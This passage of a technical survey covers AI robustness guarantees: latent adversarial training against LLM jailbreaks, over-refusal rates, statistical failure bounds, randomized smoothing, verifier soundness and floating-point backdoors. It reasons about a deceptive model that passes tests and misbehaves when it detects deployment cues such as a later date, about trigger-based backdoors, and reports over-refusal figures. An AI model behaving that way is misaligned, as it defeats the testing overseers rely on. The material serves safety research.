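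A radius that works for one model can ruin another. Assogba and colleagues applied latent adversarial training with a radius of 6.0 to four models and scored each model out of 100 before and after the training.

| Model | Safety under jailbreaks | Following instructions | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
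| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B became almost perfectly safe but nearly useless. Qwen-2.5-7B kept its abilities but remained much easier to jailbreak. Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU but 55 on following instructions, so most of the damage doesn't appear in its MMLU score.

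Knowledge tests also don't detect excessive refusal, because a model that refuses every sensitive question can still answer multiple-choice questions about history. Merzouk and colleagues tested for it with 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as safety questions about chemicals. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them. It refused 99% after standard latent adversarial training and 66% after training with their own method. In an earlier study by Sheshadri and colleagues, the trained Llama-3-8B answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The two studies used different models, training runs and tests, and a refusal rate means little without knowing how closely the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

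The targeted objective itself may encourage these refusals. When every perturbed prompt is harmful and every correct answer is a refusal, a model can do well by refusing whenever its activations are unusual. Training on harmless conversations discourages this only if some of those conversations resemble the harmful requests.

The radius here is a training setting, like the learning rate, whereas the budget in a robustness proof specifies which changes the network must withstand. A developer who raises the radius from 2 to 6 is therefore not making a stronger promise about the network.

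### Why a failed latent attack proves nothing about prompts

Latent adversarial training establishes neither of the conditions needed to turn a result about internal activations into a proof about inputs. Researchers choose the radius of the perturbation ball by testing a range of values, so nobody knows whether the ball covers all the activations that permitted inputs can produce. PGD searches the ball for the perturbation that most increases the loss, but it doesn't give an upper bound on that loss.

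The covering condition fails for most jailbreaks whatever the radius, because the ball around a prompt only contains activations for as many tokens as the prompt has. A jailbreak that adds 200 tokens produces 200 further activations, so it lies outside the ball. One could still compare the activations of the tokens that both prompts share. Assogba and colleagues match tokens in this way for their own defence, to see how a jailbreak changes the model's representation of the same request. If many of these activations moved further than the radius, the ball would clearly be too small. If none did, another jailbreak could still move them that far.

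A reply in the comments on *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests deriving the cap from the model's weights by multiplying the largest eigenvalues of its layers. With singular values instead, this is close to the Lipschitz conversion for image classifiers. It would have the same weakness, because a product over 32 layers would usually be far larger than any change a real prompt causes. It would also need a limit on how much the embeddings can change.

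Casper and colleagues train against changes to a model's internal activations because these may trigger the same faulty mechanism as some input that nobody has found. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same reason for the method. Casper and colleagues don't claim to cover real inputs, and they see it as an advantage that many internal states can't arise from any input. They also don't expect attackers to edit activations in a deployed model. The method is sensible to try when developers can't list the dangerous inputs, but whether it works has to be tested on attacks that training didn't use.

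### Evidence on transfer to new attacks

Several results support the defenders. The five backdoored models became safer when their keywords were present, although training never included the keywords. On a film-review classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that latent adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 2%. Training directly on GCG attacks reduced it to 58%, though more rounds of training might have lowered it further. The test used 100 reviews, so the true rate after latent adversarial training could be as high as about 7%.

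The result for the personality statements is more surprising, because Merzouk and colleagues never showed the model a harmful request in this training, yet attack success on Qwen3-8B fell to almost zero. Mistral-7B started with much weaker safety training, and eight training steps cut GCG's success rate from 78% to 3%. Direct harmful requests still succeeded 33% of the time, down from 79%, and PAIR succeeded 25% of the time.

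Part of this may be a general tendency to refuse or break down. In Merzouk and colleagues' experiments, training on shuffled or reversed answers also eventually lowered attack success, but it severely damaged the model's ability. Training on correct answers preserved much more ability at the same attack success rate, so the content of the statements matters. Still, a low attack success rate alone doesn't show whether a model recognises harm or has stopped answering.

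He and colleagues also found a task where latent adversarial training barely helped. A small model checks whether a password matches, and its inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, to which GCG adds 10 more. Latent adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from 92% to 88%, while training on real GCG attacks reduced it to 4%. They suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the added text is about as long as the prompt. If so, the method may do worst on changes that move activations furthest from where they started.

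Casper and colleagues report that under some settings, both latent and ordinary adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to a backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their defended Llama-3-8B by hand, by framing a question as a student's interest in history.

A more basic worry is that small perturbations can't reach some switches. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* imagines that the RSA-2048 model stores its trigger in one activation, which is very large when the factors are present and very small otherwise. If that activation has to rise from 0 to 50, an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 6 can't flip it directly, even if it uses the whole budget there. It would have to find small changes at an earlier layer that add up to 50, which could be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter proposes limiting the sum of all changes instead, so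 that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones. This would help only if the limit were at least 50, and the limit needed isn't known before the switch is found.

Training could also hide the switch from this adversary without removing it, just as several broken image defences hid their gradients from PGD. The post's commenters also raise this possibility. A stronger latent attack on the finished model could reveal a hidden switch but could not rule one out.

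### Formal guarantees for transformers

Duddu and He note that latent adversarial training has worked on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Proofs about transformers, the type of network behind these models, are limited to far smaller networks, such as the two small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition. That benchmark excludes the CIFAR-10 images that a basic version of CROWN could easily prove robust, so the remaining ones need stronger methods. A successful proof on one of them is a guarantee about pixels in a tiny network, and it doesn't carry over to prompts in a language model.

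Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because attention, the step in which each token draws information from others, multiplies numbers that depend on the same input. If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, then $a \times a$ lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as independent gives −1 to 1. A language model repeats this step in dozens of layers, and each layer starts from the loose ranges of the one before.

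He and colleagues prove a theorem about their defence that might look like a certificate. The defence tries to restore the activations of the last $L$ tokens after an attack. If it brings every one of them to within a distance $\eta$ of its original value, the next layer's attention output at the final token changes by at most

$$\eta\,\big(B_V + M_V L_\alpha (B_Q + L\,B_K)\big).$$

Here $B_Q$, $B_K$ and $B_V$ limit the size of the attention weights, $M_V$ limits the values that attention combines, and $L_\alpha$ limits how quickly attention shifts between tokens. With invented values of 2 for the three $B$ terms, 10 for $M_V$, 1 for $L_\alpha$ and 20 tokens, the bound is $422\eta$, so an error of 0.01 in the restored activations could grow to 4.2 after one layer.

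The theorem explains why He and colleagues protect a window of tokens instead of only the last one, and their experiments support this choice. On their smallest model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time with one protected token and 26% with 20. But training doesn't guarantee that the defence restores activations to within any particular $\eta$ for every attack. The bound also covers only the next attention output, many layers before the model's answer. To certify even one prompt, someone would have to prove that a value of $\eta$ holds for all permitted changes, then extend the bound through every remaining layer and show that the final margin is positive.

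## Statistical guarantees between testing and proof

Developers of large language models therefore have test results but no proofs. Test results can still support a claim about how often a model will fail if the claim comes with a stated chance of being wrong, which a failed attack does not provide.

### What passing tests supports

Suppose a model handles each case acceptably with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other cases. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After $n$ acceptable cases, the probability density of $p$ is $(n+1)p^n$. The chance that the next $m$ cases are all acceptable is $p^m$, and its average over this density is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

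$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% in the next thousand uses, 50% in the next million and 99% in the next hundred million. The risk is lower if the system can survive one failure but not two. In the next 100,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is 9.1%, but the chance of at least two is 0.8%.

These numbers depend heavily on the prior. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that the model never fails and spreads the other 50% evenly over $p$. After the same million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next million uses is about one in two million, instead of one in two. The tests make a failure rate far above one in a million very unlikely, but they can't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from zero.

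The formula also requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the tests, and an adversary breaks this condition. At $\epsilon = 1.76$, about 0.3% of the inputs to the two-neuron network have a negative margin. A tester who draws 200 random inputs has a better than even chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker can cause one every time. A change of users can also break the condition, since a model's failure rate on English prompts may be a poor predictor of its failure rate on Thai ones.

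A deceptive model, which behaves well in tests in order to misbehave in use, is a harder case. If it can't distinguish tests from use, the best it can do is fail at random. If it behaves well on each input with probability $p$, its chance of passing all $n$ tests and then failing at least once in $m$ uses is $p^n(1-p^m)$, which is highest when $p^m = n/(n+m)$. At that value, a model that has passed the tests fails at least once in use with probability $m/(n+m)$, almost the same as before. But if the model can detect something that appears only in use, such as a later date, it can pass any number of tests and the formula no longer applies.

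### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing puts the randomness in the classifier, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from any base classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class.

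Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let $p_A$ be the winning class's share of the votes over all possible noise. If $p_A$ is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 97.7%.

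The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose votes fastest. Among all classifiers with the same vote share at $x$, the worst is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If the perturbation has size $r$, the vote share for this classifier falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma\big),$$

which reaches 50% exactly at $r = R$. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote share of 90%, the radius is 0.64. A perturbation of size 0.3 leaves a vote share of at least 75%.

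The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier, so it works for networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base network may have counterexamples well inside the ball.

### The theorem and the vote count

For a large network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

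1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on its true vote share that holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.
4. If the limit is above 50%, use it in place of $p_A$ and return the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose all 100,000 votes agree and the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.001. If the true share is $p$, the chance of a unanimous vote is $p^{100{,}000}$. This chance is below 0.001 for any share below

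$$0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.999931,$$

so that is the lower limit. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.999931)$ is about 3.81, the certified radius is $3.81\sigma$. This is the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify, even for a classifier that gives every possible image the same label. A radius of $4\sigma$ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and $5\sigma$ about 24 million.

If the true vote share is at least 0.999931, the theorem guarantees that the winning class stays the same under every perturbation smaller than $3.81\sigma$, including one designed by an attacker who knows the whole network. The only source of error is the estimate of that share, which can be too high if the sampled noise happens to favour the winning class. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, so we should expect at most ten among 10,000 images.

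Brau and colleagues criticize smoothing for the computation it needs for each answer and the extra computation it needs for higher confidence. The extra computation is small when the votes are unanimous. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the permitted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$.

The first drawback is more serious, since certifying one full-size ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Returning a label without a radius took only 100 votes and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 votes. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by finding a permitted perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie.

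More noise allows larger radii but makes photographs harder to recognise. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Largest radius from 100,000 votes | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each, or a single pixel from black to white.

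### Adversarial training for smoothed classifiers

The radius grows with the vote share, so better training can increase both without changing the theorem. Raising the share from 90% to 99% increases the radius from $1.28\sigma$ to $2.33\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images cannot be expected to label noisy ones correctly.

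Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. Their attack, SmoothAdv, uses PGD to find an image $x'$ in the ball that maximises

$$-\ln \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[p_y(x' + \eta)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the Gaussian noise and $p_y$ is the base network's probability for the correct class. In training, they estimate the average from one to eight noisy copies. They then train the base network on noisy copies of the attacked image.

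Taking the average before the logarithm changes what the attack searches for. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 on one noisy copy and 0.0001 on another. The average probability is about 0.5, so the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two separate losses would give 4.6, all of it from the second copy. An attack that maximizes this average loss searches for images that fool the base network under most noise, rather than images that make the correct class lose the vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried such an attack and found it ineffective.

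The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best network for each radius.

| Euclidean radius | Training on noise only | Training with SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it doesn't prepare the network for the noise. As with the mixed losses for ReLU networks, the attack makes the later certificate larger but doesn't affect whether it is valid.

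These results can be converted to the max norm and compared with the deterministic ones. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 contains every max-norm change of up to 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so smoothing's 58% also holds for those changes. CC-Dist certified 64.4% there, with no chance of sampling error. At 8/255, the same conversion gives smoothing about 24%, compared with 35% for CC-Dist. Smoothing's advantage is therefore clearest for Euclidean changes and for networks too large to verify in other ways.

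### Verifiers that estimate their ranges by sampling

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to estimate the range that CROWN needs for each ReLU's input. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the ball, records the lowest and highest value at each neuron, and passes these limits to CROWN or a similar verifier.

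Sampled ranges can be too narrow but never too wide. In the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1$, the input to each ReLU ranges from $-2$ to 2. If the samples reach only from $-1.9$ to 1.9, CROWN's upper line becomes $z/2 + 0.95$. This line is not a valid upper limit, because at $z = 2$ it gives 1.95 while the ReLU outputs 2. The lower bound on the margin rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This bound happens to be correct, since the true worst margin is 1.5, but the calculation does not prove it because it relies on an invalid line.

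Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees to cover such gaps. Under the weaker one, after $n$ samples, there is a probability of at least $1 - R^n$ that a neuron's value is above the lowest sampled value on at least a fraction $R$ of the ball. For one limit of one neuron, about 4,600 samples are enough to cover 99.9% of the ball with 99% confidence. Covering every neuron takes more samples.

An attacker can choose an input from the part of the ball that this guarantee doesn't cover. The two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1.76$ isn't robust, even though its margin is positive on more than 99% of its square. The weaker guarantee is therefore close to a claim about random tests, although producing it involves a relaxation.

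The stronger guarantee is meant to cover the whole ball. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, to estimate how far the true minimum lies below the lowest sampled value $Y_1$. If $Y_2$ is the second lowest, PT-LiRPA lowers the limit by

$$\frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a} - 1},$$

where $p$ is the permitted error rate and $a$ describes the shape of the distribution's tail. It widens the upper limit in the same way. For a network with $k$ neurons, the total chance of error is then at most $2kp$.

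In a worked example by Marzari and colleagues, a small network has a true minimum output of $-33.0$. CROWN gives a lower bound of $-42$, sampled ranges tighten it to $-34.4$, and the corrected ranges give $-34.9$. When they applied the correction directly to the network's sampled outputs, without CROWN, the upper limit was 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. So the correction can be too small, and the method relies partly on the looseness of CROWN's bounds to make up for it.

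On seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with ten images each, PT-LiRPA certified perturbation budgets 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN's, at a stated confidence of at least 99%. That confidence is less secure than smoothing's because PT-LiRPA's correction depends on an estimated tail shape and becomes exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity, whereas smoothing's bound on the vote share is valid for any number of votes.

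The correction also grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$. Marzari and colleagues measured average corrections of about 8% to 10% with $p = 0.01$. For 99% confidence across 2,000 neurons, $p$ has to be 0.0000025, which makes the correction about 4,000 times larger. The ranges would then probably be too loose to explain the reported gains.

### Low probability estimation

Sampling can't measure a failure rate of one in a billion with a budget of 65,536 runs, because it will almost certainly find no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. Given a model $M$, a formally defined distribution $D$ of inputs and a test $C$ that returns 1 for a failure, the aim is to estimate

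$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big].$$

Wu and Hilton, of Christiano's organisation ARC, used language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when a model gave a chosen token the highest score. They defined eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens, and measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs each. They kept tokens whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs.

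Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the model fails exactly when the input contains a token that normally appears in one in a million inputs. If the new distribution includes that token in half of all inputs, each failure counts as $0.000001/0.5$, or two millionths. Half of the samples fail, so the average is one in a million, which is the true failure rate. One of the two methods adapts GCG to find inputs that cause the failure.

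The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, work without finding a failure. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial activations. If a failure needs an unusual value in both parts, each with a probability of one in 10,000, the runs will contain six or seven unusual values of each part but probably no run with both. Combining the parts gives about 43 failures among the artificial activations, a rate of one in 100 million.

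Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, followed by QLD. The simplest method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between scores, was barely better than guessing the same number for every token.

Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before producing that ranking. Some methods often returned exactly zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle, so they fitted a curve mapping each method's estimates to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the true probabilities would be unknown in real use. They scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

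Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that works in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the chosen token, varies them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one in ten activations passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. QLD did better when the score heavily penalised underestimates, so a developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer it despite its false alarms.

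Estimates for the rarest tokens are hard to check. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the measured probability used as ground truth has a typical error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, partly because their sampled activations may not match any real text. All of these experiments also drew tokens independently and considered only single-token failures, whereas a harmful answer usually depends on many related tokens.

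Later work at ARC avoids sampling. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) passes statistics such as means and covariances through the network layer by layer, somewhat as IBP passes lower and upper limits. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of sampling's for the same computation, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But the weights were random, not trained, and the inputs were Gaussian noise. The accuracy theorem concerns the average error over random networks, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

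### Training against the estimate

If the estimated probability of failure changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can lower it by gradient descent. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation adds to this because it can give an estimate above zero even when nobody has found a failing input.

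Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of about $2^{-256}$.

This suggests another version of relaxed adversarial training. The adversary proposes a distribution of inputs instead of a pseudo-input, a program estimates the probability of failure on that distribution, and training lowers the estimate. The program does part of the judge's job, but someone still has to define failure. Wu and colleagues have shown that a network can be trained on sample-free estimates in a very simple case, where it learns to imitate a random network.

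Christiano's RSA-2048 model shows a limit of this approach. If the distribution consists of random digits, the factors appear with a probability of around $10^{-300}$. Even an exact estimate would be so close to zero that training would have almost nothing to reduce. An overseer who uses a pseudo-input can instead estimate the probability that someone publishes the factors, which is far higher.

The assumption of independence can also be badly wrong. If two properties each occur in one prompt out of 1,000, independence implies that both occur together in one out of a million, but if they always occur together, the true figure is one in 1,000. Training could make this worse by teaching the model to fail in just the cases where the assumption gives too low an estimate, so that the estimate drops while the risk stays the same.

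### What is random in each method

The word "probability" refers to different things in these methods. The inputs may be random, as in ordinary testing; the algorithm may be random, as when a smoothed classifier adds noise; or the estimate may be random because it comes from a sample. More computation reduces only the uncertainty from sampling.

| Method | What is random | Effect of an adversary who chooses the input |
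|---|---|---|
| Counting passed tests | Input | The failure probability no longer applies |
| Randomized smoothing | Algorithm and estimate | None within the radius, if the vote estimate is right |
| PT-LiRPA, share of the ball | Input and estimate | The adversary can aim for the uncovered share |
| PT-LiRPA, whole ball | Estimate | None within the ball, if the corrected ranges are right |
| Low probability estimation by sampling | Input and estimate | The failure probability no longer applies |
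| Low probability estimation without sampling | Input | The failure probability no longer applies |

Language models that sample their answers are random in another way, since the same prompt can produce a safe answer a million times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The method changes the model's activations to create a version that gives harmful answers more often, samples from that version, and reweights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimate applies even if an adversary wrote the prompt, but a slightly different prompt needs a new estimate.

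## What a verifier's answer does and does not cover

Unlike a smoothing certificate, a deterministic verifier's proof has no stated chance of being false, but the network can still fail in use. The verifier may have a bug, or the network running on a real computer may differ from the mathematical function in the proof. Fixing one of these problems usually leaves the other in place. The property proved may also not be the one people wanted, as when a network gives the same wrong answer for every input in the region checked.

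### Training networks with hidden counterexamples

When only one verifier can prove a property and no attack can refute it, it is hard to tell whether the verifier is unusually good or broken. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for 100% of a vision-transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result was later found to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. The benchmark was unlikely to expose the error because its developers had removed the images that PGD could attack successfully.

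Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks with counterexamples that they already know:

1. Generate random inputs with random labels from two classes, keeping their norm balls apart.
2. For half of the inputs, choose a random point near a corner of the ball and give it the wrong label.
3. Train the network to misclassify these chosen points, while using adversarial training to make it robust everywhere else.
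4. Attack the finished network and discard every planted counterexample that the attacks expose.

The two training goals conflict because adversarial training tends to remove the planted counterexamples, so Zhou and colleagues adjusted both. For the first goal, they required the wrong class to lead by only 0.01, since a larger lead makes the counterexample easier to find. For the adversarial training, they reused perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data, because training only on the newest ones often undid robustness to earlier ones.

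The resulting counterexamples lie in very small misclassified regions. On one network with a budget of 0.5, they were on average 0.00026 from a correctly classified point.

The benchmark has 26 small networks with nine architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It contains 206 counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps found. Each network also comes with ten ordinary inputs, so developers can't assume that "proved" is always the wrong answer.

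### Which verifiers gave false proofs

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou. Any "proved" on an input with a hidden counterexample is certainly false.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | The same two | 7 of 10 |
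| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | The same two | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh neurons, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | None | – |
| PyRAT | None | – |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library both verifiers used, in how it handled average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a window over the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When that was false, it computed invalid bounds and gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Nobody has found the exact cause of Marabou's errors, though Marabou's developers suspect the connection to the Gurobi solver.

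Competitions have mostly checked verifiers by comparing their answers with each other. Agreement can be weak evidence that an answer is correct, because two tools that use the same library can give the same wrong answer, as with the shared bug.

A clean result on this benchmark is also limited evidence. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not handle the vision transformers, and a verifier that always answers "unknown" would pass every test.

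A verifier can also be tested without planted counterexamples, by running the network on sampled inputs and checking whether the results lie within the verifier's bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, does this. In the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1$, the first ReLU outputs 2 on the input $(1,1)$. If a verifier had given that neuron an upper bound of 1.5, this run would show that the bound is wrong.

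### How the competition checks answers

The 2026 competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but this penalty works only if the organisers can identify wrong answers. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample.

Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, because computers round their results. But a tolerance on the input enlarges the norm ball, which changes the problem. The two-neuron network is robust at $\epsilon = 1.7499$, where its worst margin is 0.0002. With an input tolerance of 0.0002, a tool could submit the point $(1.7501, 0)$, where the margin is $-0.0002$. One tool could then correctly prove the network robust on the original ball while another submitted a valid counterexample from the enlarged ball.

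The 2026 rules therefore require the input to satisfy the original limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its counterexample can't count against another tool's proof.

This makes the check reproducible, but the reference run also rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid on one system and invalid on another.

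### Results in 2026

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for Vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN.

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty: Agate (955), NeuralSAT (94), nnenum (58), SuperSimple (14), ACT (10), SobolBox (2), CORA (1) and α,β-CROWN (1). These totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure soundness directly. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples, which probably explains most of its penalties. It received 661 of them on the text benchmark, where the best tools found 662 counterexamples.

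Two benchmarks were designed specifically to test verifiers. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as ReLU networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the benchmark's developer knows which ones. SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark. The other is a version of SoundnessBench with 60 problems. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples on it, while Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 45. But α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, which its own team proposed. The penalty reduced its score there from 590 points to 440, so Vibecheck won the benchmark with 530.

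The penalty doesn't always discourage guessing. SobolBox received credit for all 204 of its unsound "true" answers, and at most two others were penalised. Before the organisers rescaled the scores, the 204 answers earned 2,040 points, while penalties took away at most 300.

The 2023 vision-transformer benchmark produced another result that is hard to judge. ACT received credit for proofs on all 200 problems because no tool found a counterexample, while α,β-CROWN, the next best tool, proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but Marabou's 2023 result looked much the same before anyone discovered the error. The 20 hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench's vision transformers would be a useful test for ACT.

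### The largest networks

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG-16 problems, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15. Some of these problems allowed a change to only one pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 colour values. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unsolved.

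The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A large network can be manageable if the permitted input changes make few neurons unstable. Transformers can be hard to verify even when they are tiny, because their operations are difficult to bound. Even VGG-16 has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter language model.

### When the running network differs from the proved one

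Even if a verifier has no bugs, its proof may not hold for the deployed network. The proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks nearly always use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of binary digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues illustrate this with very short sums. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, the next number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53}+2$. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ again, so

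$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

The number format matters too. The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in single precision (32-bit) but 1 in double precision.

Many verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting interval always contains the exact answer. It also contains the deployed network's answer if the network adds the numbers in the same order and format, but it may not if the order differs. The following example uses $\omega = 2^{53}$ and adds from left to right.

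| Order of addition | Result on the computer | Interval from a verifier using this order |
|---|---|---|
| $1 + 1 + \omega - \omega$ | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| $\omega + 1 + 1 - \omega$ | 0 | 0 to 4 |

A verifier that adds the terms in the first order proves that the sum is exactly 2. This is the correct sum, but a computer that adds them in the second order gets 0. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, since it would also give 2.

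Verifying with the second order would cover both results here, but no simple rule works for every sum. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

In practice, the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. Parallel computation can even change it from one run to the next.

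### Networks that detect where they are running

Szász and colleagues used these sums to build backdoors. They gave an MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and connected it so that its result determined whether the network gave its normal labels or wrong ones.

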